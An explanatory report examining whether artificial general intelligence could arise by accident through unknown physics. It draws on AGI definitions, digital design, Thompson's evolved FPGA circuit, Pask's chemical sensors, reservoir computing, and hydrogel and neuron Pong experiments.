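# Could artificial general intelligence be created by accident through unknown physics?

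## What does the scenario claim, and where does the idea come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can learn and do most of the intellectual tasks people can do. Companies and researchers have tried to build it for decades, mostly by writing and training software. In the accidental scenario, somebody instead builds a device or makes a material that computes in a way they do not understand, and it turns out to be generally intelligent.

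### What would count as AGI

Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on military technology, for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can reason with general knowledge. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001. Their framework, written at Google DeepMind, divides general intelligence into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They propose comparing a system on each faculty with a sample of adults who have finished secondary school. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

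Both groups judge a system by what it can do. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) argued for this approach in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, after reviewing nine earlier definitions. By their definition, a tank of chemicals would count as AGI if it performed well enough, regardless of how it worked and even if no one had yet used it outside the laboratory. They also require the ability to learn new skills, so a crystal that could only factor enormous numbers would not count.

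Whether AGI already exists depends on the definition. After OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said much the same. Neither gave a definition or a test, and AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that researchers have no generally accepted test. The accidental scenario is about how a machine becomes general, so it remains a question even for people who think engineers have already built AGI on purpose. The lack of a test matters more, because if experts cannot agree about a system that answers questions in plain English, they might well overlook general intelligence in a device that nobody thought to question.

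AGI implies nothing about consciousness. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth writes that intelligence is mainly about doing, while consciousness is mostly about being. A conscious creature has experiences. People often confuse the two, and in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser quotes a Google vice president, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, complaining that many who now say "AGI" are really asking whether a machine has a soul.

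Intelligence and consciousness may be harder to separate in practice than in concept. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) raises the possibility that research on AGI and research on artificial consciousness are deeply intertwined, since the capacities people associate with consciousness are useful for general intelligence. The paper also cautions that researchers chose their markers of consciousness by studying humans, who are both conscious and intelligent, so the markers may only detect intelligence. The accidental scenario does not depend on whether the machine feels anything, only on what it can do.

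### Unknown physics, and accidents

People can mean three things by "unknown physics", and evidence for one is seldom evidence for the others.

"Unknown physics" can mean a fundamental law or force that nobody has discovered yet. In the 1860s, for example, physicists could not explain how the Sun had kept shining for so long, because nobody knew of the nuclear forces that power it.

It can also mean an uncharacterised effect, one that obeys known laws but that nobody has identified or measured in a particular device or material. For example, a loudspeaker can buzz when a phone lies beside it. Textbook electromagnetism fully explains the buzz, but the owner may not know which wire is acting as the aerial.

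Finally, "unknown physics" can refer to unexplained computation, where people know the physics but not how the system produces its behaviour. For example, engineers can account for every transistor in a phone that unlocks for the right face. They cannot say how the many numbers in its neural network, which were set by training rather than chosen by a person, combine to tell one face from another. This is the loosest use of the phrase and by far the best attested in real machines, but it does not support the idea of new forces.

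"Accident" is also ambiguous. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, a database of risks drawn from 74 earlier frameworks, call a risk unintentional when it is an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal. This definition covers a case in which nobody sought intelligence at all, such as a chemist creating a general intelligence while looking for a better battery material. It also covers a case in which people sought a narrower system and got a general one. Language models come close to the second case, while the first has no comparable example. Developers train these models to predict the next word of a text, and, as Musser reports, Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that this single task had already produced general intelligence. Other researchers disagree, but it is undisputed that the models learned to do things outside their direct training.

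Whichever sense one has in mind, the scenario needs several things to be true at once:

1. A substrate capable of rich computation. The substrate is the physical stuff that carries out a computation, such as silicon, a chemical mixture or nerve cells. It needs a great many internal states, and its response to a new signal has to depend on earlier ones.
2. A process that organises the substrate. Most arrangements of a complicated material do nothing useful. Selection, in a broad sense, can find the rare ones that do: it scores an arrangement against a measure of success, the objective, and moves towards arrangements that score better. Evolution does this by trying out variants and keeping the better ones. Training a neural network usually means calculating how to adjust the numbers inside a single network so that its score improves, and repeating this many times.
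3. Contact with information about the world. A system cannot come to know about faces, prices or weather unless signals that vary with them reach it.
4. Enough scale, in parts, in running time and in the amount of information. Some worms learn with a few hundred nerve cells, and nobody calls them generally intelligent.
5. Outputs that can affect something. Without them the system could do no tasks, and selection would have nothing to test.

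Unknown physics would mainly affect the substrate. A strange effect might make a material's behaviour richer than anyone suspected, or reduce the scale needed, but it would not organise the material or teach it anything about the world. Accidental AGI is therefore much more plausible when people are building a narrower system, because they deliberately supply the organising process, the information and the outputs, and only the breadth of the system's abilities is unexpected. If nobody were trying to create intelligence, all three would have to come together for other reasons.

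### Earlier versions of the idea

The idea that a machine might become intelligent without anyone planning it is old and has appeared mostly in fiction. In Gizmodo's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics*, the researcher Alexander Wissner-Gross described a long-standing and largely implicit speculation that someone would build an immensely powerful computer, which would at some point pass a critical threshold of intelligence. The writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge suggested that large computer networks might "wake up". These versions don't involve unknown physics, because the computers in them are ordinary ones, only bigger or better connected.

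The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy gave a more systematic treatment in *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015). He sorted the ways an AI system could become dangerous into a table of eight cells. The table divides them by timing, before or after deployment, and by cause: on purpose, by mistake, through the environment, or independently, meaning that the system modifies itself. The accidental scenario fits best in the cell for the environment before deployment, which Yampolskiy reserved for complete systems that people obtain from some unknown source.

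His examples are exotic. Astronomers searching for extraterrestrial intelligence might extract an AI from a signal. Somebody might find one through a random search of the space of possible minds, or by uploading an animal's mind. Or people might one day build a compiler (a program that turns code into something a machine can run) for DNA, feed it the inactive stretches sometimes called junk DNA, and get unexpected side effects. The DNA example is the closest to this report's question, because people would be running a process they did not understand. But the surprise would come from the code, since the compiler would work as designed and the physics would be familiar.

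Yampolskiy did not name unknown physics among the sources, and he considered it most likely that people would directly design or evolve any advanced intelligent software. He was also writing about danger, and whether an AGI was created by accident does not determine whether it is dangerous. The scenario fits even less well in the classification by Slattery and colleagues. That classification attributes each risk to a human decision or an AI system's action, or places it in a residual category for interactions and unclear cases. It has no entry for the physical environment as a cause.

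Nobody appears to have published a work devoted to the whole scenario, so the arguments for and against it have to come from research on its parts.

### Why AI research ignores the substrate

One reason for the neglect is a result Alan Turing published in the 1930s. He described an abstract machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules, and showed that one such machine, called the universal machine, could imitate any other if given a description of it. Ordinary computers are physical approximations of the universal machine, with limited time and memory.

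In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, the physicist David Deutsch argued that AGI must be possible because computation is universal. Given enough time and memory, a program on a general-purpose computer can imitate, to any degree of detail, whatever the laws of physics make an object do. A brain is a physical object, so some program could do what a brain does. AGI therefore needs no special material, and researchers may as well use whatever is cheap and reliable. Deutsch also mentioned the suggestion that the brain relies on physics beyond quantum theory. He called it implausible as an explanation of human abilities but left his reasons for another occasion.

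Researchers disagree about how far universality extends. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth distinguishes two theses. The modest one is that a Turing machine can compute any function that a physical system can compute. The bold one, which is closer to Deutsch's, is that a Turing machine can compute anything that a physical system does. Seth finds the bold thesis unconvincing, partly because digital computers can only approximate continuous processes, and small errors grow in chaotic systems.

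The Conversation's *The modern phlogiston* objects more bluntly that a computed model of fire does not burn anything, so a computed model of a brain might not think. Whether this objection works depends on whether thinking is more like burning or more like arithmetic, since a simulated calculator really does add. If AGI means the ability to do intellectual tasks, a simulated reasoner that gets the right answers has done them, and the objection applies more to consciousness.

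*What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025) criticises standard measures of intelligence for treating it as a property of software alone. Software acts only through something that interprets it, and a suitable choice of interpreter can make any program score as optimal on one well-known measure. On this account, the physical machine is part of what makes a system intelligent.

Deutsch's condition about time and memory also matters, because a conventional computer may need an enormous amount of either to imitate what a piece of matter does in an instant. Universality means that unusual physics isn't necessary in principle, but an unusual material might still make some computations far more efficient. Universality also supports the scenario in one respect, because if no particular substrate is necessary, none that can compute richly enough is ruled out in advance.

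### How digital circuits suppress stray effects

The other reason for ignoring the substrate is an engineering practice, the digital abstraction, which treats voltages as only 0 or 1. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017) introduces it with an example of an analog system that fails. A voltage represents the brightness of a point in a picture, with 0 volts for black and 1 volt for white. It passes through a row of blocks, some of which copy the voltage while others invert it, turning V into 1 − V. With an even number of inverters, the picture should come out unchanged, but it comes out slightly blurred because heat, neighbouring wires and small differences in manufacture make each block add a little error, ε. Since V + ε is also a valid brightness, the error can't be distinguished from the signal, and the errors accumulate.

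Engineers solve this by giving up most of the range. They let low voltages mean 0 and high voltages mean 1, and leave a forbidden zone between them where a circuit's behaviour carries no guarantee. They also hold outputs to a stricter standard than inputs, using four thresholds, which MIT's *The Digital Abstraction* (2023) sets out in this order:

V_OL < V_IL < V_IH < V_OH

A device must send a 0 at or below V_OL but accept anything up to V_IL as a 0. It must send a 1 at or above V_OH but accept anything from V_IH upwards as a 1. The noise margins, V_IL − V_OL and V_OH − V_IH, are the gaps between what one device may send and what the next must accept. Agarwal and Lang (2007), in *Circuits and Electronics*, call the resulting rule, that valid inputs guarantee valid outputs, the static discipline.

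For example, a 5-volt circuit might have thresholds at 0.5, 1.5, 3.5 and 4.5 volts, so that both noise margins are 1 volt. One device sends a 0 at 0.4 volts, and interference on the wire adds 0.8. The next device receives 1.2 volts, which still counts as a 0. If that device is a copier, it sends out a new 0 at no more than 0.5 volts, which removes the disturbance. In symbols, a digital stage f gives f(V + ε) = f(V) as long as ε stays within the margin, whereas an analog stage passes the error to the next stage. Restoring the signal takes power, because the device has to push the voltage away from the forbidden zone.

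This leaves very little room for an unknown physical effect to act inside a processor. The next device erases any effect smaller than the noise margin, while a larger one flips a bit, and the user sees a wrong result or a crash. Yampolskiy lists such flips, from cosmic rays or manufacturing defects, among the ways an existing AI system might become dangerous after deployment, but calls them highly unlikely. To amount to a computation of its own, a stray effect would have to flip bits repeatedly in an organised pattern, which engineers would investigate as a fault.

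The protection does not cover unexplained computation. A neural network is just as hard to understand on a flawless digital chip, because the difficulty comes from the numbers it has learned, not from the voltages. The protection also holds only where designers follow the static discipline. A process that arranges a circuit without regard for thresholds or timing, and tests only its output, can produce a circuit that relies on any physical effect that happens to help.

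## Can a search exploit physical effects its designers do not understand?

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex ran an evolutionary search on a real chip and described it in 1996 in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*. The finished circuit worked, but three years later he still could not fully explain how.

### Thompson's experiment

The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of small logic cells. A user sets the cells' functions and connections by loading bits into the chip's memory. Thompson used a 10-by-10 corner of the grid. Each cell took 18 bits, so 1,800 bits specified a whole circuit.

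Thompson wanted a circuit that could distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock, or with a capacitor that charges at a known rate, but he provided neither. A cell passes on a signal within about five nanoseconds, while the waves repeat every millisecond and every tenth of a millisecond. The cells therefore had to time intervals at least 20,000 times longer than their own delays, which many people thought was impossible.

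The search was a genetic algorithm, a program that imitates evolution, and it started from 50 random strings. A desktop computer loaded each string into the chip, fed in five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and measured the average output voltage. In simplified form, the score was:

score = | k₁ × (average output at 1 kHz) − k₂ × (average output at 10 kHz) |

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counted, so a circuit could give the higher output for either tone. Thompson chose the constants k₁ and k₂, which are almost equal, so that a circuit that copied its input would score zero. When he set both to exactly 1, such circuits scored slightly above zero, and the population got stuck on them.

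The program copied the best string unchanged into the next generation. It made the other 49 from parents chosen with a bias towards higher scores, usually mixing two strings and then flipping 2.7 bits on average. Each test took about five seconds, and the 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

The best of the first 50 circuits put out a constant 5 volts regardless of the input. By generation 220, the best circuit mostly copied its input but added a ripple too fast for the chip's logic to respond to. By generation 650, the best circuit's output stayed high most of the time for the 1 kHz tone. Later circuits produced waveforms that Thompson said would look "utterly absurd to a digital designer". The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100.

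The waveforms looked absurd because the circuit was not digital. A logic gate is a small group of transistors that amplifies strongly and gives clean 0s and 1s only if the designer follows rules for connecting it. Thompson imposed no such rules, so the search could use voltages and timings that digital design rules out.

### A timer nobody could find

To learn which cells mattered, Thompson fixed their outputs at constant values, one after another, and left each one fixed if performance did not suffer. Only 32 of the 100 cells were necessary. Several of the 32 had no wired path to the output. Fixing one of them badly degraded the circuit's performance, although no other cell received its signal. He suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

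By 1999 Thompson and Paul Layzell, a colleague at Sussex, had found that the circuit responds to the length of a single pulse, the high half of the wave, rather than counting waves. The pulse lasts 0.5 milliseconds for the slower tone and 0.05 for the faster one, and the output settles on the right value within 200 nanoseconds of its end. Yet the circuit appears to do nothing during the pulse. Its gates reach fixed values within about 20 nanoseconds and stay there, and its power consumption drops to the resting level. Thompson and Layzell built a detector on the chip for internal pulses too short to see from outside, and it detected none.

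So something stored the length of the pulse while no gate was switching. The researchers ruled out hidden activity, such as circulating glitches or beats between two fast oscillations. They also ruled out metastability, in which a circuit hovers between 0 and 1, and the slow warming of the chip by its own current. A computer simulation of the circuit never reproduced the behaviour, and neither did a copy built from separate small chips. The logic diagram could not explain it either, because the first ancestor that responded to frequency had the same diagram as its immediate predecessor, which did not respond.

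Thompson and Layzell did explain what happens once the pulse ends. One part of the circuit starts to oscillate in one of two ways, depending on how long the pulse lasted, and the other parts convert this difference into a steady output. The conversion depends on exact delays along a few connections. The cells without wires to the output all lie on or next to those connections, and they tune the delays. Varying the delays in simulation had an effect similar to interfering with the cells.

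They could not identify what made the oscillation start in one way or the other. They guessed that it was a stray capacitance that slowly gained or lost charge during the pulse. Layzell still offered this only as a possibility three years later, when he and Jon Bird summarised the work in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002).

Any two conductors that lie close together can store a little charge, so a stray capacitance would be ordinary physics. If this explanation is right, the timer is an uncharacterised effect and does not support the idea of an undiscovered law. It does show how easily an effect can escape detection, since two specialists who were looking for it could not identify it in a circuit of 32 cells.

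### Chance and selection

Thompson's program tested 50 strings in each of 5,000 generations, or about 250,000 in total. There are 2¹⁸⁰⁰ (about 10⁵⁴²) possible strings of 1,800 bits, so it tried roughly one in 10⁵³⁶ of them.

That fraction does not prove that random guessing would have failed, because many of the untried strings might also work. None of the first 50 random circuits showed any ability, which suggests only that fewer than about 6% of random circuits have some. For a rough estimate, suppose that all 18 bits of each of the 32 necessary cells had to be exactly right, while the other cells could be anything. A random string would then contain Thompson's circuit with a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁷⁶, or about 1 in 10¹⁷³. This estimate is too low, because some of those bits make no difference and other circuits could do the same job. But 250,000 random tries would have a good chance of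 success only if it were too low by a factor of about 10¹⁶⁸.

Selection avoids these odds by rewarding partial success. If only one string of 1,800 bits is correct, and each test shows only whether the whole string is right, a search can do no better than guess, and it could take 10⁵⁴² guesses. If each test instead shows how many bits are right, the search can flip the bits one at a time, keep every flip that raises the score, and finish within 1,800 flips. Real circuits are harder because the effect of one bit depends on the others. Even so, Thompson's search made its last visible improvement after only about 205,000 tests.

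The objective therefore had to reward partial success. In earlier attempts, which failed, Thompson had recorded only whether the output was above or below the voltage that separates a 0 from a 1. A circuit whose output differed very slightly between the tones would have scored nothing. The later scoring method gave such a circuit a small score, so it left more offspring.

A search can make progress through changes that bring no immediate improvement. In *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* (1995), Thompson, Inman Harvey and Philip Husbands give the example of a score that rises only when two bits are both 1. Changing 00 to 01 doesn't raise the score, but it leaves 11 only one change away. Harmless changes like this let a population drift until an improvement is one step away. With too many mutations, however, the population loses the improvements it has already made.

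Chance can provide a starting point. In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (2021), Derek Whitley, Jason Yoder and Nicklas Carpenter evolved circuits on a modern chip and usually had to try only a few dozen random ones to find one that scored just above zero. Traces of a simple ability may be common in a rich substrate. The difficulty for accidental AGI is turning a trace into a useful ability, which in these experiments took a process that measured small differences and acted on them many thousands of times.

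### Sensors that nobody designed

Thompson had chosen the pin through which his circuit received its input, but Layzell later evolved circuits that used an input he had not chosen. He built a board on which a computer could connect transistors in almost any arrangement, and used ten transistors to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, without capacitors. Bird and Layzell report that 10 of the 20 runs came within 1% of the target frequency.

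Some other circuits scored well without oscillating steadily, apparently by amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory. A radio needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current, and the circuits got both from copper tracks on the board that ended at an open switch. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when somebody brought a hand close. Such circuits could score well because Layzell rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise. He did this to get the search started, having found that oscillation almost never arises by chance among transistors. Each test sampled the output for just two milliseconds, and the radio signal was steady enough over that time to pass.

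Nobody had planned the aerial. Bird, Layzell and colleagues described the radio again in *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (2003), and the journal printed a correction after an editing change implied that the researchers had arranged the aerial. Other circuits also depended on their surroundings. Some oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, circuits worked only while Layzell's oscilloscope was measuring them, because it gave them a path to ground.

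The radio is relevant to one of the conditions for accidental AGI, contact with information about the world, because it shows that a search can create an input channel that nobody provided. However, the circuits used the radio signal only as a ready-made wave and extracted no information from it about the computers that sent it.

In the 1950s, the British cybernetician Gordon Pask grew a sensor by a very different method, which Bird and Ezequiel Di Paolo (2008) reconstruct in *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines*. Pask put platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution and passed a limited current through it. Threads of iron grew where the current was strongest and dissolved where it stopped. When the dish responded as he wanted, he increased the current, which allowed more growth but did not determine its shape. The threads were also sensitive to vibration, temperature, acidity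 and magnetic fields, so any of these could become an input.

One night in 1956 or 1957, Pask and his collaborator Stafford Beer hung a microphone out of a window above Baker Street in London and exposed the dish to the sound of the traffic. Beer remembered that Pask studied it and said, "It's growing an ear." In further experiments, Pask trained a dish in about half a day to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone. He also grew threads that detected magnetism and others that detected acidity.

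In Pask's dish, the threads competed with one another for current, rather than a population of designs competing. The material itself changed, whereas some later work leaves the material alone and trains only a readout. There is much less evidence for Pask's result than for Thompson's circuit. Pask published an account in 1959, but the story of the first night comes from Beer, who wrote it down more than 40 years later and could not remember exactly how they had rewarded the dish. Peter Cariani (1998) regarded Pask's devices as the only ones built until then that determined for themselves what was worth sensing, but he called them rudimentary and said they did this "in an extremely limited way". *Metasensor* (2024) describes Pask's attempts to evolve physical sensors as still unique and reports that little has followed them or Thompson's work.

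### Moving a circuit to another chip

Thompson's circuit worked perfectly over a range of about 10 °C, which the chip had gone through during the search. In *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’* (1998), Layzell called this range small by conventional standards. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C or cooled it to 23.5 °C, the frequencies it could separate shifted and its output began to flicker. Moving the best circuit to a different area of the same chip lowered its score by about 7%. It also did worse on another chip of the same model.

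The loss was sometimes easy to repair. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score on the new area, and after 100 more generations of evolution on that area, Thompson had a perfect circuit again. To make the result more reliable, he proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures. Only circuits that worked on all of them would score well, so relying on the quirks of a single chip would give no advantage.

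For many years, researchers had difficulty checking any of this. Xilinx stopped making the type of chip Thompson used, and later FPGAs had secret configuration formats, so researchers no longer knew what each bit did. Checking became easier after engineers worked out the format of the Lattice iCE40, a cheap modern chip.

Whitley and colleagues used this chip to evolve an oscillator like those Thompson produced in the 1990s. It reached the target frequency, but its output varied by as much as 100 Hz. They then loaded the circuit onto three more chips of the same model. It produced no output on two of them and ran at a completely different frequency on the third. When they heated the original chip to 62 °C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude and then the output stopped, but normal behaviour returned as the chip cooled. A simple loop of cells that they designed by hand ran on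 all four chips they tried, at frequencies within about 6% of one another. Small differences between chips could stop the evolved circuit but only changed the speed of the hand-designed one.

*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) repeated Thompson's tone experiment on an iCE40, using a set-up that could load over 130 times more circuits per second than earlier set-ups. This shows that a tone discriminator can be evolved in another laboratory and on another chip. But because the circuit and chip were different, the result cannot show what stored the pulse length in Thompson's circuit.

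### Strange designs from ordinary physics

A search can also produce baffling designs that rely on no unidentified physical effect. Since the early 2020s, Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton has published AI-assisted designs for antennas and radio circuits, including 30 to 120 GHz power amplifiers presented in 2025. Their method, inverse design, starts from the behaviour an engineer wants and works back to a shape that would produce it. The shape can be a grid of tiny squares, each either metal or empty, and the pattern may look random. Designers find it hard to explain why a particular pattern works.

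The physics is standard electromagnetism, and the design process depends on engineers being able to calculate it. *Multiport Analytical Pixel Electromagnetic Simulator (MAPES)* (2025) presents a simulator for AI-assisted design of such circuits, and in *K-TRAIL* (2026) a simulator guides the program that generates them. *Multi-Solution Inverse Design of Pixelated Patch Antennas Using an Autoregressive Transformer* (2026) uses a neural network of the type used in chatbots to search for several antenna patterns that meet the same specification.

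A search that tests its candidates in a simulator can exploit only the effects that someone has written into the simulator. An unknown capacitance or a radio signal from the next desk cannot help a candidate, because neither exists in the program. The same limit applied to an earlier slow oscillator that Thompson evolved in simulation. Layzell reports that it produced its slow wave from the beat between two fast ones, which is ingenious but explicable. The AI-designed chips are therefore close to unexplained computation.

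Manufacturers mostly prefer simulation because they need designs that work on every copy of a chip. As a result, most automated design today cannot exploit uncharacterised physical effects, except in searches that test candidates on physical devices.

### How far the abilities went beyond the objective

Thompson's experiment supports one part of the accidental scenario. It showed that a search can build a working device around a physical effect that its designer did not know about and could not identify afterwards.

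The circuit worked in a surprising way, but it did the task Thompson had set. Accidental AGI would require a system that could do far more than its objective rewarded. The tone circuit did a little more. The program tested it at only two frequencies, but it also gave a steady, correct answer for all frequencies above 4.5 kHz or below 1.6 kHz, and it could judge a single pulse. These abilities are closely related to the original task. An objective that rewards telling two tones apart does not reward memory, planning or language, and none appeared. The radio circuits did less than Layzell wanted, because they could score without oscillating.

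The devices were also tiny. Thompson's circuit gave a yes-or-no answer using 32 cells, and Pask's dish separated two tones. Thompson and colleagues pointed to natural evolution as proof that the same approach can produce complex systems given enough resources, but a physical search has to test every candidate on real hardware, and tasks that last longer than a burst of sound take longer to test. Engineers also can't speed up the search by dividing it among many devices if a circuit that works on one fails on the next. Testing each candidate on many devices at once would solve that problem, but it would also favour circuits that rely on effects common to all of them, which engineers are most likely to have measured already.

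## Can materials that nobody designed as computers learn?

Thompson's search had to test hundreds of thousands of arrangements of a chip to find one that worked. Physical reservoir computing skips this step. Researchers feed signals into a complicated material without changing it or needing to understand it, and train only a simple layer that reads its response.

This makes it easy to overestimate how much the material itself has learned. If a tank of water helps a computer to recognise speech, the learning may have happened in the water, in the layer that reads it, or in the adjustments the experimenters made. Where it happened matters because an accidental AGI would have to become organised without people intending it.

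### Computing with a bucket of water

Two equations describe a reservoir computer:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

y(t) = W x(t)

Here u(t) is the input at step t, x(t) is a list of measurements of the material's state, and y(t) is the answer. The material supplies f, the rule that turns one state into the next. Training changes only W, a table of weights.

A useful material has to do two things. One is to remember recent inputs. Take the rule x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + u(t), where u is the input and x starts at zero. A pulse of size 1 followed by a step with no input leaves x at 0.5, while the reverse order leaves it at 1, so you can tell the order from a single reading of x. After ten more steps with no input, less than a thousandth of either value remains. Ripples in a tank fade in a similar way.

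The material also has to combine its inputs in a way that a weighted sum cannot. The standard test is XOR, which should output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, a and b, is 1. Suppose a program outputs 1 whenever w₁a + w₂b is greater than a threshold θ. It must output 0 when both inputs are 0, so θ cannot be negative. It must output 1 when only one input is 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than θ. But then their sum is also greater than θ, and the program wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1. If one spot in the material reacts only when both signals arrive, its reading is ab, and the weighted sum a + b − 2ab gives the right output in all four cases.

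If the columns of a matrix X hold the recorded states and those of Y hold the desired answers, the weights with the smallest squared error are usually W = Y Xᵀ (X Xᵀ)⁻¹, which a computer can calculate in one step.

Chrisantha Fernando and Sampsa Sojakka tested the idea with water in *Pattern Recognition in a Bucket* (2003). According to an online catalogue entry by Dragicevic, four LEGO motors shook water in a transparent tank above an overhead projector while a camera filmed the ripples. A perceptron, a simple program that compares a weighted sum with a threshold, then processed the images. The system solved XOR, although Fernando and Sojakka admitted that using some 700 extra measurements was excessive for this task.

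They then converted recordings of one person saying "zero" and "one", 20 times each, into motor signals. According to Heil (2021), in a blog post about the experiment, the perceptron classified about 99% of the recordings correctly from the ripples and 75% from the sound data. Both figures are for the recordings used to train the perceptron, so they show that the water made the two words easier to separate, but not that the system would recognize them from a new speaker.

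Everything the system learned was in the perceptron's weights, and the water would ripple the same way before and after training. Still, the experiment suggests that a substrate rich enough for simple computation is easy to find.

### Gold particles, stray atoms and DNA

In other experiments, researchers adjust the material from outside. *Evolution of a designless nanoparticle network into reconfigurable Boolean logic* (Bose, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015) describes a disordered cluster of gold particles between electrodes. Each particle is so small that one extra electron on it repels the next, so current flows only when the voltage is high enough to overcome the repulsion. The particles therefore act as switches, but nobody decided how to connect them.

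The researchers wanted the cluster to act as a logic gate, which turns two inputs of 0 or 1 into one output. A genetic algorithm, the same kind of program Thompson used, varied the voltages on the remaining electrodes. New Atlas reported that there were six of these control voltages. With the right voltages, a single cluster could act as any of the 16 possible two-input gates, a job that would take about ten transistors in a conventional circuit.

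The system learned six numbers, which a computer stored and applied. Like Thompson's search, this one could exploit interference between neighbouring parts, but unlike his timer, the network can be simulated from known physics. *A kinetic Monte Carlo Approach for Boolean Logic Functionality* (Mensing, van der Wiel and Heuer, 2023) used established principles to model electrons hopping between particles, and the simulated networks also worked as logic gates. Adding electrodes helped, especially near the output. Research on such networks continues, for example in *Nanoparticle Networks for Neuromorphic Computing* (2026).

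The gold network worked only at temperatures close to absolute zero. In 2020 Chen and colleagues, from the same group at the University of Twente, reported a silicon version that also worked at room temperature. In their device, electrons hopped between boron atoms scattered through the silicon. After evolving all the logic gates, they evolved voltage settings that picked out small patterns of four pixels in images of handwritten digits. They then trained an ordinary linear classifier on the device's output, so only part of the learning was in the voltages. The classifier identified the digits much more accurately from this output than from the raw pixels.

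Evolving the voltages was slow. Physics World's *Electrically tuneable network learns fast* describes the group's solution. They trained a deep neural network to imitate the device, searched for good voltages on the imitation, and then applied them to the real silicon. This meant that even more of the learning happened outside the material.

DNA can recognise patterns without using electronics in the process. In 2024 Constantine Evans and colleagues mixed 917 kinds of short DNA tile that could assemble into any of three shapes. They presented each image of 30 by 30 pixels by setting the concentration of each tile according to the brightness of a pixel. Tiles that belong together in one of the shapes start to assemble sooner if they are all plentiful, and the growing shape then uses up tiles that the other shapes need. After about 150 hours, the mixture had correctly sorted all 18 training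 images into three categories.

A computer did the training beforehand by working out which pixel should control which tile. The DNA carried out the classification but did not improve with practice. The physics was also already understood, because the design relied on predicting how the tiles would assemble.

### The gel that improved at Pong

Strong, Holderbaum and Hayashi (2024) seemed to go further in *Electro-active polymer hydrogels exhibit emergent memory*. They connected a soft, water-filled polymer gel to a simplified version of Pong, a video game in which a paddle has to hit a moving ball. The gel's ions (charged particles) move quickly in an electric field but drift back slowly when it stops. In a preliminary test, 20 volts raised the current through a nearby pair of electrodes to 2 milliamps at once and then gradually to 2.4. The gel had a memory in the sense that when the researchers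 turned the voltage off and later on again, the current went straight back to 2.4.

For the game, six pairs of electrodes applied a field to the part of the gel that corresponded to the ball's position. Three sensors measured the current at the top, middle and bottom. A computer fitted a curve to the three readings and put the paddle at the curve's peak.

Over 21 runs, the paddle's hit rate in the middle region rose from 50% to 60% in about 24 minutes. The average rally grew from 4.3 hits to 5.1, an improvement that would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0004). When the researchers disconnected the stimulation or sent it to the wrong places, rallies were much shorter and did not improve significantly.

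These controls show that the gel needed accurate information about the ball, but not that it learned to play. Strong and colleagues acknowledge that the gel received no signal distinguishing a hit from a miss. Ions gathered where the field had been, and a fixed rule moved the paddle to where the ions were. Following the ball's usual positions is a reasonable strategy in Pong, so a better record of those positions produced a better score. If the aim had been to avoid the ball, the same gel with the same rule would have got worse.

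The control with misplaced stimulation also fits this interpretation. The wrong wiring stayed the same throughout each run, so a system that learned from its mistakes could have adapted to it, but the gel did not. The gel has a useful memory, but the skill came from the paddle rule, which people wrote.

### Nerve cells in a dish

Nerve cells change their connections in response to activity, so here the material itself can learn. They are also the least understood material in these experiments. The basic chemistry and electricity of a nerve cell are well known, but nobody can fully explain how a network of them comes to perform a task.

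*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) describes DishBrain, a system of cells from mouse embryos and human stem cells grown on a chip covered with electrodes. It had 800,000 cells, according to Monash University's *Brain cells in a dish learn to play Pong*. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position in Pong through the place and rate of their pulses. The computer moved the paddle up or down depending on which of two other areas of the culture was more active.

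Unlike the gel, the cells received feedback. After a hit, every electrode delivered the same brief burst at 100 pulses per second. After a miss, the cells received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation, and the ball restarted in a random direction. The researchers chose this feedback because of a theory that nervous systems act in ways that make their input more predictable.

Across 399 sessions, rallies were longer in the last 15 minutes of play than in the first five with both the mouse and the human cells. They did not become longer with a paddle that moved at random, cells that received no information about the ball, or chips that held only nutrient fluid. The human cells played worse than most of these controls at first and better than all of them later.

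In another 486 sessions, the researchers varied the feedback. Cells that received the usual signals improved. Cells that got a silent pause after each hit or miss did not improve significantly, and neither did cells whose game continued after a miss, even though they still received the ball's position. Cortical Labs, the company behind the work, says on its website that its neurons "taught themselves how to play Pong". More accurately, the cells changed, and the experimenters' feedback loop determined the direction of the change.

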